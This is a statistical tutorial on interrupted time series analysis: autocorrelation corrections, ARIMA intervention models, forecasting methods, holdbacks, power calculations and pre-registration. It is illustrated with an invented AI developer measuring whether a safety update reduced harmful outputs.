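The Durbin-Watson statistic of 1.86 showed no sign of autocorrelation, but REML estimated the autocorrelation, r, at 0.23. All the methods estimate a drop of similar size, but whether chance could explain it depends on the method.

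### Which methods give honest intervals

Researchers use simulations to check which of these intervals is right, because nobody knows the true effect in real data. They set the effect themselves and calculate the share of 95% intervals that contain it. This share is called the coverage, and it should be 95%.

In simulations by Turner and colleagues, all the methods estimated the effect without bias, but coverage was below 95% in most scenarios. When autocorrelation was present, the coverage of ordinary regression got worse as the series got longer. Newey-West, which they ran with a bandwidth of one, had coverage below 90% except in the longest series with weak autocorrelation. REML did best in series of more than about 12 points. With the Satterthwaite adjustment and more than 30 points, its coverage reached or exceeded 95%, but the wider intervals made real effects harder to detect. Below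 12 points, they recommend ordinary regression with no correction, because autocorrelation was estimated so poorly that correcting for it did more harm than ignoring it. They suggest a minimum of 24 points for a study.

Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023), in *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*, made the task harder by not telling the methods what kind of autocorrelation to expect. They simulated 20 patterns in which the correlation lasted up to three time points, with series of 20, 50, 100 and 300 points. Average coverage was:

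| Method | All lengths | 20 and 50 points only |
|---|---|---|
| Prais-Winsten | 92.2% | 88.0% |
| Autoregressive moving-average model, chosen by fit | 88.3% | 80.8% |
| Newey-West | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| Ordinary regression | 81.3% | 84.3% |
| The true error model | 82.9% | 65.2% |

The model in the last row did worst in short series, even though it generated the data. Estimating its three autocorrelation parameters from only 20 or 50 points makes the standard error both too small and unstable. Prais-Winsten uses a slightly wrong autocorrelation pattern, but it has only one parameter to estimate. A stronger small-sample adjustment, the Kenward-Roger method, largely corrected the coverage of the true model. However, in a 50-point test with no autocorrelation, it lowered the chance of detecting the effect from 42% to 33%.

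Bottomley and colleagues applied the methods to 155 months of real hospital admissions for childhood pneumonia in Kenya, during which a pneumococcal vaccine was introduced. Every method estimated a reduction of between 26% and 28%, but the intervals differed. Ordinary regression gave 12% to 40%, Newey-West 6% to 43%, and Prais-Winsten −2% to 47%. They say it is not obvious which of the corrected intervals is most appropriate, so even a series longer than the invented developer's does not settle which correction to use.

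They found little difference between the methods in series of more than 100 points, but that may not hold when autocorrelation lasts much longer than three time points. Linden (2026), in *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors*, compared Newey-West with Prais-Winsten on one treated series and four control series, using 720 conditions with 2,000 datasets each. When disturbances faded slowly, Newey-West's coverage for a change in trend fell from about 80% at 10 time points to between 45% and 50% at 100, because the bandwidth did not grow enough to cover correlations that extended over more and more of the series. Prais-Winsten's coverage stayed above 90%. The pattern for level changes was similar but milder.

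Linden compares Newey-West and Prais-Winsten on invented daily blood glucose readings from five medical practices over 360 days. The true effect of a program at one practice was −0.08 units a day. In the dataset with the most complicated autocorrelation, Newey-West gave −0.14 (−0.19 to −0.10), which is highly significant, but the interval excludes the true effect. Prais-Winsten gave −0.09 (−0.25 to 0.06), an interval that includes both the true effect and zero. A developer who applies Newey-West to a year of daily logs could likewise get a highly significant but wrong estimate of a safety update's effect.

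Choosing the wrong number of lags mattered much less. When the data followed a two-lag process, Prais-Winsten performed almost the same whether it corrected for one lag or two. Under three-lag processes, its false positive rate was still about 10% to 13% instead of 5%.

*Beta Regression with Autoregressive Errors for Interrupted Time Series Analysis* tested proportions in series of 100, 200 and 400 points, again with 2,000 datasets per condition. It compared the beta model with a logistic-type regression that used Newey-West standard errors. These are some of the coverage figures for a slope change:

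| Autocorrelation | Points | Beta model | Newey-West |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lag, r = 0.4 | 100 | 91% | 83% |
| One lag, r = 0.4 | 400 | 94% | 85% |
| One lag, r = 0.7 | 100 | 85% | 64% |
| One lag, r = 0.7 | 400 | 93% | 71% |
| Three lags, slow to fade | 100 | 57% | 34% |
| Three lags, slow to fade | 400 | 74% | 34% |

The comparison favors the beta model because the simulation generated its data from that same model. It also limited Newey-West to a bandwidth equal to the true number of lags. With r = 0.7 and a bandwidth of one, the correction multiplies the variance by 1.7 when it should multiply it by 5.7, so a longer bandwidth would have narrowed the gap. The bottom rows are more worrying because the beta model's intervals still missed the true effect about a quarter of the time after 400 points, despite its advantages. The tests also started from proportions of 5% or more, far above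 the invented harmful-output rate of 0.04%.

Taken together, the simulations support different choices for different lengths:

| Points in the series | Favored method | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 12 | Ordinary regression, uncorrected | No method can estimate r well |
| 12 to 100 | REML (Turner and colleagues), or Prais-Winsten from 20 points (Bottomley and colleagues) | Intervals are usually somewhat too narrow without a small-sample adjustment |
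| More than 100 | Prais-Winsten or REML, or an autoregressive count or beta model that suits the data | Intervals can be far too narrow if disturbances last for weeks |

With 120 daily points and about 40 harmful outputs a day, the hypothetical developer could use Prais-Winsten or REML on the log of the daily rate for its main result. It should choose between them before seeing the estimates. It could then run Poisson regression with Newey-West standard errors at several bandwidths, such as 4, 7 and 14 days. If the confidence interval keeps widening as the bandwidth increases, the autocorrelation probably lasts longer than an AR(1) model allows. False-date tests, which repeat the analysis at dates with no update, can also reveal intervals that are too narrow.

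## Box-Jenkins models of the same series

Prais-Winsten regression fits a straight trend and corrects for the autocorrelation around it. A Box-Jenkins model, which most software calls ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), doesn't require a straight trend. It predicts each day's value from recent values and recent prediction errors, which helps when the harmful-output rate drifts in ways that a straight line doesn't fit.

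For the invented developer, the series is the logarithm of the daily harmful-output rate. The logarithm falls by 0.002 a day, and the update lowers it by 0.288, a 25% reduction in the rate.

### The parts of the model

In these equations, "today" means today's log rate:

| Part | Equation | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive term | today = constant + a × yesterday + new error | Disturbances fade gradually, as when fewer people try a jailbreak each day |
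| Moving-average term | today = constant + new error + m × yesterday's error | Disturbances end abruptly, as when the developer always blocks a jailbreak the day after it appears |
| Differencing | change = today − yesterday | The rate drifts and does not return to a fixed average |
| Weekly term | today = constant + s × same day last week + new error | Sundays resemble other Sundays |

The notation ARIMA(2,1,0) means two autoregressive terms, one round of differencing and no moving-average terms. A second set of numbers gives the same three counts for the seasonal part, so ARIMA(1,0,0)(1,0,0)₇ predicts today's value from yesterday's value and the value on the same weekday last week.

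Autoregressive and moving-average terms require a stationary series, meaning that its average and variance stay constant and that the correlation between two days depends only on how far apart they are. Taking logarithms often steadies the variance, and differencing removes a trend. The analyst can add day-of-week indicators to the model if the weekly cycle stays the same throughout, or subtract the value from seven days earlier if the cycle changes, which loses the first week of data.

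### Choosing and checking the terms

*Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models* (Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson, 2021) describes the three stages of the Box-Jenkins method for health researchers. In the first stage, identification, the analyst plots the series, differences it if it has a trend, and examines its autocorrelation and partial autocorrelation functions. If the partial autocorrelations drop to near zero after two days while the autocorrelations fade slowly, the series probably needs two autoregressive terms. If the pattern is reversed, it needs moving-average terms. Real series often fit neither pattern, and many analysts let software search for the best combination of terms.

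The second stage is estimation, usually by maximum likelihood. The analyst compares candidate models with a measure such as the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra terms. The criterion cannot compare models with different amounts of differencing, because those models are fitted to different data. The fitting method can also affect the estimates. The documentation for SAS, a statistics package, includes Box and Tiao's model of Los Angeles ozone as a worked example, in which one of the seasonal coefficients depends noticeably on the method.

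In the third stage, the analyst checks whether the residuals look like independent noise, typically with a plot and the Ljung-Box test, and tries other terms if they do not. Textbooks often recommend at least 50 time points, but Schaffer and colleagues say this figure has no empirical basis and that noisier series need more.

### Adding the update

An intervention model adds the update's effect to the ARIMA model, which now describes only the background noise. Box and Tiao built these effects from a few simple variables:

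| Variable | Value on each day | Effect it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 before the update, 1 from then on | Immediate and lasting |
| Pulse | 1 on the day of the update, 0 otherwise | Gone after a day |
| Ramp | 0 before the update, then 1, 2, 3 and so on | Growing by the same amount each day |

A fourth shape, the gradual step, multiplies the step by w / (1 − dB). B stands for "the previous day's value", so the expression means:

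effect today = d × effect yesterday + w × step

Suppose the update applies only to new conversations, and about half of the remaining old ones end each day. With w = −0.144 and d = 0.5, the effect builds up like this:

| Day after release | Effect on the log rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.144 | 13% |
| Second | −0.144 × 0.5 − 0.144 = −0.216 | 19% |
| Third | −0.216 × 0.5 − 0.144 = −0.252 | 22% |
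| Fourth | −0.252 × 0.5 − 0.144 = −0.270 | 24% |
| Eventually | −0.144 / (1 − 0.5) = −0.288 | 25% |

The whole effect arrives at once if d is 0, and it grows as a ramp that never levels off if d is 1. Applying the same formula to a pulse gives an effect that starts suddenly and then fades. *Interrupted time series model* (Hamaker and Mulder, 2026) also combines a pulse with a step, which would suit a jailbreak fix that users partly get around. With d = 0.8, a pulse of −0.672 and a step of −0.021, the fix halves the rate on its first day, but the reduction shrinks to about 20% after a week and eventually to 10%.

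The invented developer could not estimate d from its data. With 45 harmful outputs a day, chance alone moves the daily rate by about 15%, which hides the difference between an immediate change and one that takes three days. The developer should work out the shape of the change from its deployment records.

The update's effect also needs its own equation, separate from the noise. Some analysts put yesterday's log rate into an ordinary regression next to the update indicator, which forces the effect to build up as fast as random disturbances fade. If the coefficient on yesterday's log rate were 0.5, an update coefficient of −0.144 would mean an eventual reduction of 25%, but an analyst could easily misread it as 13%.

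### What differencing does to the trend and the effect

Subtracting the previous day's value changes every part of the series:

| In the log rate | In its daily changes |
|---|---|
| A steady fall of 0.002 a day | A constant of −0.002 |
| A step of −0.288 at the update | A single change of −0.288 on that day |
| A ramp of −0.005 a day from the update | A lasting step of −0.005 |
| Independent daily errors | Errors with an autocorrelation of −0.5 between neighboring days |

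The analyst must therefore difference the step and ramp variables too, as SAS does in its ozone example. Most software does this automatically. An analyst who differenced only the outcome by hand would get a coefficient of about −0.005 for the step, which looks like a slightly steeper decline instead of a sudden drop.

The last row arises because each day's error raises one change and lowers the next. A moving-average coefficient of −1 cancels this exactly and brings back the straight trend. Coefficients between −1 and 0 mean that the underlying rate really does drift, and the more it drifts, the less the older data reveal about the counterfactual. For the invented update:

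| How the underlying rate moves | Moving-average coefficient | 95% interval for the rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Along a straight line | −1 | 0.67 to 0.84 |
| Drifts at random by about 3% a day | −0.82 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| Every daily fluctuation is permanent | 0 | 0.49 to 1.15 |

In the middle row, the counterfactual starts from a weighted average of recent days, with three-quarters of the weight on the last week before the update. In the bottom row, the estimate depends only on the day before the update and the day after it.

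The constant represents the average daily trend, and some software leaves it out by default. If it is left out and the moving-average coefficient is close to −1, fitting the model amounts to assuming a flat rate and comparing two averages, which would give a rate ratio of about 0.67 instead of 0.75.

### How the noise model can absorb the effect

If an analyst chooses the ARIMA terms from all 120 days without accounting for the update, the drop on day 61 looks like autocorrelation, because low days follow low days for two months. In the invented series, even with independent daily errors, the autocorrelation between neighboring days would be about 0.6, compared with less than 0.2 if there had been no update. The analyst might then difference the series or add a strong autoregressive term, and the model would treat the update's effect as one more lasting disturbance.

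If the step and ramp have roughly the right shape, including them when choosing the terms largely prevents this. Choosing the terms from the earlier period alone is even safer, but the developer then has only 60 days of data.

### Restricting refills in Australia

Schaffer and colleagues illustrate the method with a policy on quetiapine, an antipsychotic that Australian doctors were prescribing for unapproved uses. From January 2014, new prescriptions for the 25 mg tablet could not include refills, where previously they could include up to five. The series has 36 monthly totals before the change and 12 after.

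Pharmacies dispensed the tablet 33,160 times in December 2013 and 24,827 times in January 2014, a drop of 8,333. They had also dispensed 5,844 fewer in January 2012 than in the month before, and 5,084 fewer in January 2013. Australians pay less for medicines once their spending for the year passes a threshold, so many of them stock up in December.

The researchers expected an immediate drop followed by a further decline, so they included a step and a ramp. They differenced the series once for its upward trend and once for its yearly cycle, and an automatic search chose ARIMA(2,1,0)(0,1,1)₁₂. The Ljung-Box test found no sign of remaining autocorrelation (p = 0.50). These were the estimates:

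| Term | Change in monthly dispensings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Step | −3,285 | −4,465 to −2,104 |
| Ramp, per month | −1,397 | −1,606 to −1,188 |

Their ramp equals 1 in the first month, so the estimated effect in January was −3,285 − 1,397, or 4,682 fewer dispensings than expected. The estimated reduction grew to 6,079 in February and about 20,000 in December, slightly more than half of what the model predicts without the policy. Patients could presumably keep using refills from older prescriptions for a while, which may explain part of the gradual decline. A ramp cannot continue forever, and Schaffer and colleagues say the results apply only up to December 2014.

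An online tutorial, *Chapter 9 Interupted Time Series (ITS) (2)*, reanalyzes the same data with one more round of differencing, after a test suggested that the series was still not stationary. The test covered all 48 months, including those after the policy. Differencing turns a ramp into a lasting step, so the policy may have caused the series to fail the test. The new model's moving-average coefficient was −0.98, which almost cancels the extra differencing. Because the model included the step and ramp, their estimates changed little, to −3,375 for the step and −1,513 a month for the ramp.

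### Small counts and changing traffic

ARIMA models assume roughly normal errors, so they suit rates and large counts but not small counts. If a developer graded only 5,000 turns a day, some days would have no harmful outputs, and the log rate for those days would be undefined. Weekly totals would avoid the zeros, but each would have a chance error of around 30%. An autoregressive count model would be a better choice.

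To adjust for traffic volume, an analyst can model the log rate, which fixes the coefficient on log traffic at one, as an offset does. If the analyst instead models the log count with log traffic as a regressor, the software estimates that coefficient.

Other regressors can improve the predictions only if the update does not affect them. The share of requests the model refuses would be a bad choice, since a safety update may change it directly. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* (2026) suggests treating each regressor as an outcome and testing whether it changed on the date of the update.

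### When the two methods agree

An ARIMA(1,0,0) model with a time trend and a step is a segmented regression with first-order autocorrelation. It should give nearly the same estimate as Prais-Winsten regression, and it did in the 190 public health series that Turner and colleagues reanalyzed, but the ARIMA intervals were wider in 71% of the series. The typical series had only 41 points.

The choice of terms can affect the interval even in longer series. For the Kenyan vaccine data, Bottomley and colleagues used software to select the error model, which resulted in two moving-average terms instead of the two autoregressive terms used in the original study. With the automatically selected model, the 95% interval for the reduction in pneumonia admissions was 5% to 45%, while the Prais-Winsten interval included zero.

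Schaffer and colleagues consider segmented regression enough for a series with a fairly straight trend and simple autocorrelation, and it is easier to explain than ARIMA. ARIMA is worth the extra work when the trend before the update drifts irregularly, when the weekly pattern is complicated, or when autocorrelation remains after the regression. The invented developer's series has none of these problems, so an ARIMA model would mainly be a check on the regression.

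*Impacts of Chinese national centralized volume-based procurement policy targeting meropenem on prescription* (Lin, Wang and Cai, 2025) applied segmented regression and ARIMA to 51 months of data from one Chinese hospital to study a national purchasing program that cut the price of meropenem, an antibiotic of last resort. Segmented regression estimated an immediate fall in monthly spending on the drug of 132,000 yuan (95% interval 46,000 to 219,000), and ARIMA estimated 118,000 (46,000 to 190,000). For spending on the whole class of related antibiotics, the regression found significant changes in both level and slope, but ARIMA found neither significant. Lin and colleagues called these results contradictory and drew no conclusion.

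Two estimates can be similar even if only one is statistically significant, so an analyst should first compare their sizes. If the sizes match and only the intervals differ, the cause is probably how each model handles autocorrelation. Lin and colleagues' regression used Newey-West standard errors, which are often too small in a series of this length, so the wider interval may be the right one. If the sizes differ, the two models probably extend the earlier trend differently, and the developer should report that the estimated effect depends on the counterfactual.

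Agreement between the two methods does not prove that the update caused the change. Both methods found a jump in the hospital's spending on alternative antibiotics, but Lin and colleagues did not attribute it to the meropenem program, because other purchasing programs covered some of those drugs.

### Forecasting from the earlier period alone

Box and Tiao's forecasts of ozone in Azusa used only the readings from before the new car standards. Menchetti, Cipollini and Mealli (2021), in *Estimating the Causal Effect of an Intervention in a Time Series Setting*, develop this idea into a method called Causal-ARIMA. The analyst fits an ARIMA model to the data before the change, forecasts the later period, and subtracts the forecast from the observed values. The update cannot influence the noise model, and the analyst does not have to guess the shape of the effect.

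They tested it on 1,000 simulated series of daily data with a weekly cycle, comparing it with an ARIMA model that included a step. These figures show how often the 95% intervals contained the true effect three months after the change:

| True effect | ARIMA with a step | Causal-ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| 10% increase | 90% | 94% |
| 25% increase | 68% | 94% |
| 100% increase | 24% | 94% |
| Irregular rise and fall | 0% | 94% |

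The step model probably did badly on large increases because a fixed percentage of a fluctuating series is a different amount each day. On a log scale it is the same amount, so the invented developer would avoid that problem, but an irregular effect would still cause errors. The step model was more precise, with intervals about a third as wide as Causal-ARIMA's. For a 10% increase, its typical error was 12% of the effect, compared with 38% for Causal-ARIMA.

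The invented developer would lose less precision if its rate follows a straight line with independent errors. Forecasting from the first 60 days then gives an average rate ratio of 0.75 with an interval of 0.65 to 0.87, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 from the regression with a step. If the rate drifts by 3% a day, the forecasts soon become too imprecise to use. By the sixtieth day of the forecast, the counterfactual of 35.5 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns would have an interval of at least 22 to 57. *Triggered* (2026), a study of how outside events affect extremist groups, limits this problem by forecasting only one week past each event.

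A forecast that is too high one day will probably be too high the next, so the developer cannot simply add up the daily intervals to estimate how many harmful outputs the update prevented. *Public salience mobilizes nationwide responses to violence against women* (2026) uses a bootstrap, which resamples the model's past errors to simulate many possible courses of the series without the event, and subtracts each one from the observed series. The developer should convert each simulated log rate back into a count before adding up the days.

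Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, introduced a popular alternative, which Google released as a software package called CausalImpact. It builds the series from separate parts, such as a trend, a weekly cycle and a regression on other series. The trend has two equations:

level tomorrow = level today + slope today + random change

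slope tomorrow = slope today + random change

This model becomes the straight line of segmented regression if there are no random changes, and the drifting model with a moving-average term described above if only the level changes randomly. Any ARIMA model can be written in this general form. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with assumptions about how large the random changes are likely to be and updates them using the data from before the intervention. Brodersen and colleagues warn that letting the slope wander freely can produce implausibly wide intervals in longer forecasts, and they offer a version in which the slope tends to return to a long-term average.

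The regression part can make the forecasts much more precise. If harmful outputs in another product rose and fell with those in the updated product before the update, their levels afterward help predict the counterfactual. The method can consider many such control series, and it gives little or no weight to those that did not help predict the pre-update data. But it assumes that the update did not affect the control series. If the update also made the other product safer, the predicted counterfactual would be too low and the developer would underestimate the reduction.

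## Planning the study: randomised holdbacks, series length and a written protocol

The methods so far all predict what the old version would have done after the update. A developer that plans ahead can observe this directly with a holdback, by randomly assigning each account to the new or old version and comparing the two groups' harmful-output rates over the same days. The developer should assign accounts rather than single turns, because a conversation that switches between versions mixes their effects.

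A falling trend, an election or a viral jailbreak affects both groups alike, so none of them distorts the comparison. Neither does another release that reaches everyone, unless it changes how well the update works. For the invented update, the size of the holdback matters in two ways:

| Accounts kept on the old version | Days needed for an 80% chance of detecting the fall | Extra harmful outputs in that time |
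|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 25 |
| 10% | 19 | 28 |
| 50% | 8 | 60 |

If the developer kept the 10% holdback for all 60 days, the standard error would be about 0.058. That is nearly the same as the 0.056 from segmented regression, and the developer would not have to assume that the old trend would have continued.

These figures hold only if harmful outputs are independent. If they came in batches of four, each test would take four times as long. Persistent abusers are a bigger problem because each is randomly assigned to one group and stays there throughout. The analyst can allow for this with a bootstrap that resamples whole accounts instead of single turns.

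A holdback can still give a biased estimate if people cross between versions. Some have several accounts or use the product without logging in. If 20% of the holdback's turns come from the new version, its rate falls from 40 to 38 per 100,000 turns and the rate ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.79, which understates the update's effect. Deliberate crossing exaggerates the effect. Suppose people whom the new version refuses open new accounts until they reach the old one, and obtain three extra harmful outputs a day there. In a 10% holdback, the daily count rises from 6 to 9, or 60 per 100,000 turns, and the update appears to have halved the rate. Counting only accounts that existed before the release prevents most of this exaggeration.

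Users also influence each other, which statisticians call spillover. Someone in the holdback may discover a jailbreak that works on both versions and post it. If an update bores abusers, a whole forum of them may leave only once every member has the update, so a holdback would miss part of the benefit.

### The objection to withholding a safety fix

One objection to a holdback is that it leaves some users with a version the developer believes is more harmful. Health researchers face the same objection. *Implementation of an ai-enabled multimodal emergency care system* evaluates a system that three counties in Anyang introduced at the same time for equity reasons, which left no region for comparison.

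The objection is strongest when one failure could be catastrophic, such as help with a biological weapon, or when earlier tests leave little doubt that the update works. The developer should then release to everyone and accept weaker evidence. In other cases, the developer may not know whether the update helps, and an update that makes the model more harmful would hurt far more people if everyone received it at once. A short holdback also does little harm in the invented example. Keeping 10% of accounts on the old version for 19 days allows about 28 extra harmful outputs, while the update prevents about 850 in 60 days.

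In a staggered rollout, nobody waits long for the update. *Nationwide implementation of personalized outcomes forecasts to support physical therapists* is the protocol for a Dutch study that adds a new region every month. Developers often release in stages anyway to catch bugs, so they only need to randomise who gets the update first. If the invented update reached another random 10% of accounts each day, comparing accounts with and without it on each of the first nine days would give a 76% chance of detecting the fall, with a typical interval of 0.61 to 0.93.

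If the update has to reach everyone at once, the developer can still pick the date at random. *Platform evaluation and lessons learned with IT-supported patient recruitment* used this approach to test software that finds patients for clinical trials, because many centers in a control group were expected to drop out. A random date prevents the developer from timing the release to a peak in harmful outputs, when the rate would probably have fallen anyway. The developer can also replay logged conversations, generating new responses with both versions. This exposes no user to the old version, but it cannot show how people would have reacted.

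### How often the design agrees with randomised trials

Researchers have tested interrupted time series by reanalyzing randomized trials. They leave out each trial's control group, estimate the effect from the treated group's series alone, and compare that estimate with the trial's result.

Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reanalysed eight randomised trials of changes in health care as interrupted time series in *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*. One trial tested two interventions, so there were nine comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% intervals from the two methods overlapped. An earlier reanalysis of a single trial had also found agreement. But wide intervals overlap easily, and only four of the eight trials had at least six time points on each side of the intervention, which Fretheim and colleagues consider the minimum.

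In one of the overlapping pairs, the two estimates had opposite signs. British hospitals had set up special units for patients with chest pain. The trial analysis estimated that the share of these patients admitted to hospital rose by 1.5 percentage points (−2.7 to 5.8), while the time series showed a fall of 5.2 points (1.3 to 9.0). The time series may be closer to the truth, because admissions had been rising slightly in the hospitals that got the units and falling slightly in the others, and the trial analysis did not account for those trends.

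In the ninth comparison, the time series showed a clear but false benefit. English doctors received brief educational messages about diabetes, and the share of their patients who met a blood sugar target stopped declining. The series was long, with 24 points before the messages and 35 after, but the decline stopped at the same time among patients whose doctors received no messages. Fretheim and colleagues could not find out why, and they warn that it may be impossible to predict which studies need a control group.

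A larger failure comes from Oregon, which in 2008 used a lottery to offer Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, to 30,000 of the 90,000 people on a waiting list. Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, studied emergency room visits among the 24,646 participants who lived around Portland. Over the next 19 months, lottery winners made 0.10 more visits each than losers, an increase of 10%. The researchers then analyzed the winners alone, with 31 fortnightly points before the lottery and 41 after:

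| Method | Estimated change in visits per person | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | +0.10 | 0.03 |
| Interrupted time series | −0.28 | 0.09 |
| Adjusted for flu cases | −0.29 | 0.10 |
| Sign-up period modeled separately | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Each winner's own notification date | −0.23 | 0.06 |
| Plain before-and-after comparison | +0.04 | 0.01 |

All four time series estimates had the wrong sign, and three of them were statistically significant. So a developer could try several versions of a time series model, find that they agree, and still be wrong about the direction of the effect.

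The likely cause is the way people joined the waiting list. Sign-up opened in January 2008, and hospitals may have encouraged uninsured patients to apply when they came in. The list would include many people who had just visited an emergency room. Their visits climbed before the lottery, and the regression extended that climb into the future. Baicker and Svoronos compare this with Ashenfelter's dip, named after an economist who noticed that people's earnings fell just before they entered job training, because losing a job led them to enroll. A search for the largest break in the Oregon series found it at the start of sign-up, not when the insurance began.

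Safety updates often follow a week with unusually many harmful outputs, and this timing can cause the same error. Suppose the invented rate rises by 50% for the last five days before an update and would have returned to normal without it. Even if the update does nothing, segmented regression will show an immediate reduction of about 14%. If the model includes a slope change, the apparent reduction will grow to about 30% by the sixtieth day. Baicker and Svoronos advise against the design when a dip or spike comes just before the change, or when researchers chose participants based on the outcome they hope to change. An update that applies only to accounts with recent violations has the second problem.

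Comparison groups make the design much more reliable. St. Clair, Hallberg and Cook (2016), in *The Validity and Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design*, checked time series with comparison schools against three randomized trials in education. They found no bias where the earlier trends were clear and easy to model. Sims, Anders and Zieger (2022), in *The Internal Validity of the School-Level Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design*, report that in the two trials with steady earlier trends, the estimates differed from the trial results by no more than 0.02 standard deviations of schools' average scores. In the third, where the trends were unstable, the estimates were far off.

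Sims and colleagues added four English trials and found an average bias of 0.03 standard deviations. None of those trials found a clear effect, so we can learn little from any one comparison. *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* combines 12 studies from several fields, and all but one came within 0.10 standard deviations of the benchmark. These results are reassuring only for developers with a comparison group, such as users in a country where the update arrives later.

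### Releasing country by country

Corpus and colleagues had a comparison group in their Change.org study, because the United States, Britain and Canada received the AI writing tool eleven weeks before Australia. Their main method was difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the treated group. Dividing is more natural for harmful-output rates. If the rate falls by 30% where a developer has released an update and by 10% where it hasn't, the rate ratio is 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78.

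The tool made the median petition longer by about 54 words, or 49% (95% interval 47 to 60 words). It did not make petitions more successful. The share that drew a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the interval ran from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3.

Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. The researchers checked this by confirming that Australia's earlier trends ran parallel to those of the other countries. New Zealand and India failed the check, so the researchers used them only in a second analysis with synthetic controls, which match the treated countries' past with a weighted combination of untreated countries. This analysis gave consistent results.

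Even Australia's trend in the number of people writing petitions was not parallel, so the researchers used a Bayesian structural time series, the method behind CausalImpact, to forecast that number from data before the launch. The launch countries had 354 fewer petition writers than forecast, with an interval from 2,167 fewer to 1,263 more.

A developer can follow the same procedure by examining the earlier data for each outcome before choosing a method. But releasing by country gives weaker evidence than releasing to randomly chosen accounts. With only one main comparison country, an Australian news event during those eleven weeks could have looked like an effect of the tool.

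### Calculating whether the study can detect the effect

The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Simulation is the most flexible way to calculate it, because the developer can include the problems it expects in its own logs:

1. Write down the expected traffic, harmful-output rate and trend for each day without the update. Estimate the overdispersion and autocorrelation from old logs.
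2. Multiply the rates after the release by the smallest effect worth detecting, such as 0.75.
3. Draw a random count for each day. For day 61 of the invented example the average is 45, but one draw might give 52 and another 39.
4. Analyze the simulated series exactly as planned for the real one, and record whether the interval for the rate ratio excludes 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times. The share of intervals that lie wholly below 1 is the power.
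6. Repeat everything with a rate ratio of 1. If much more than 5% of the intervals exclude 1, the method gives false alarms and its power figure is meaningless.

With 1,000 repetitions, a power of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Many researchers treat 80% as the minimum. For a fall of 25%, with 60 days on each side and a trend in the model, the approximate results are:

| Conditions | Standard error | Power |
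|---|---|---|
| The invented example with independent counts | 0.056 | Over 99% |
| Dispersion of 4 | 0.112 | 73% |
| Dispersion of 4 and autocorrelation of 0.3 | 0.149 | 49% |

Using a longer history is often the easiest improvement, because the old logs already exist. If the developer adds another 60 days of data from before the update, the power in the last row rises from 49% to about 73%. This only works if the trend stays straight and no other release interrupts it. A long undisturbed history may be hard to find, because Vasilyev's monitoring suggests a rate of about three unannounced changes in 120 days.

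The number of harmful outputs matters more than the number of points. Suppose the harm is rarer, at 5 per 100,000 turns, and the developer can grade only 10,000 turns a day. It would expect to find one harmful output every two days, or about 30 in the 60 days before the update and 22 in the 60 days after it if the rate fell by 25%. Even if the developer knew there was no trend and compared the two totals, the standard error would be 0.28 and the power about 18%. If the model included a trend, the standard error would be about 0.56 and the power about 8%, barely above the false alarm rate.

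A significant result from this study would also exaggerate the update's effect. If the first period had 30 harmful outputs, the second would need 16 or fewer for the interval to exclude 1. That is an apparent fall of at least 47%, nearly double the true reduction of 25%.

To reach 80% power with 60 days of data on each side of the update, the developer would have to grade about 74,000 turns a day if it doesn't need to estimate a trend and nearly 300,000 if it does. At 10,000 turns a day, it would need more than a year on each side in the first case and nearly five years in the second. A holdback removes the need to estimate a trend, but it doesn't produce more harmful outputs to count. The developer could instead sample risky conversations more heavily or study a broader category of harm. If neither is possible, it should conclude that it cannot tell from its logs whether the update reduced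 harmful outputs.

### What to write down in advance

A protocol is a dated plan that the analyst writes before seeing the results. Without one, the developer can choose the start date, the threshold for harm or the statistical model that makes the update look best, perhaps without realizing it. The invented developer's protocol might contain:

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release date | Day 61, taken from deployment records |
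| Main outcome | Harmful outputs per 100,000 graded turns, with written rules for borderline cases |
| Grader | One fixed version, prompt and policy text, applied to both periods in random order |
| Effect shape | An immediate and lasting jump, with a slope change as a secondary check |
| Main analysis | Prais-Winsten regression on the log of the daily rate, with day-of-week indicators |
| Exclusions | Employees' test accounts, and any day with less than half the usual logs |
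| Stopping date | Day 120 |
| Smallest effect that matters | A 10% reduction |

The stopping date matters because repeated checks produce false alarms. If the update had no effect, a developer that tested a holdback ten times as the data accumulated and stopped at the first significant result would still find an effect about 19% of the time. The developer should still watch for a rise in harmful outputs, but the protocol should say how large a rise would trigger a withdrawal of the update.

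The developer can interpret the result by comparing its interval with the smallest effect that matters, here 0.90. An interval of 0.67 to 0.84 lies entirely below 0.90, so the reduction is large enough to matter. An interval of 0.93 to 1.04 rules out a worthwhile reduction, while one of 0.80 to 1.05 is inconclusive. If the developer reported both of the last two as "no significant effect", readers could not tell a failed update from an inconclusive study.

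A protocol is still useful after the release if the developer writes it before regrading the logs and records what they have already seen. Of 44 published protocols that two studies examined in 2026, 17 were for analyses of existing data.

### How closely researchers follow their protocols

In the first of those studies, *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias*, Nguyen, Turner and colleagues (2026) searched 22 databases for protocols of interrupted time series in health care and compared them with the published results. About a quarter of the 553 outcomes they identified appeared in a protocol but not in the results. Of the 388 outcomes they could check for discrepancies, 52% had been dropped, added, or moved between primary and secondary status. The original researchers gave a reason for only 28% of those changes.

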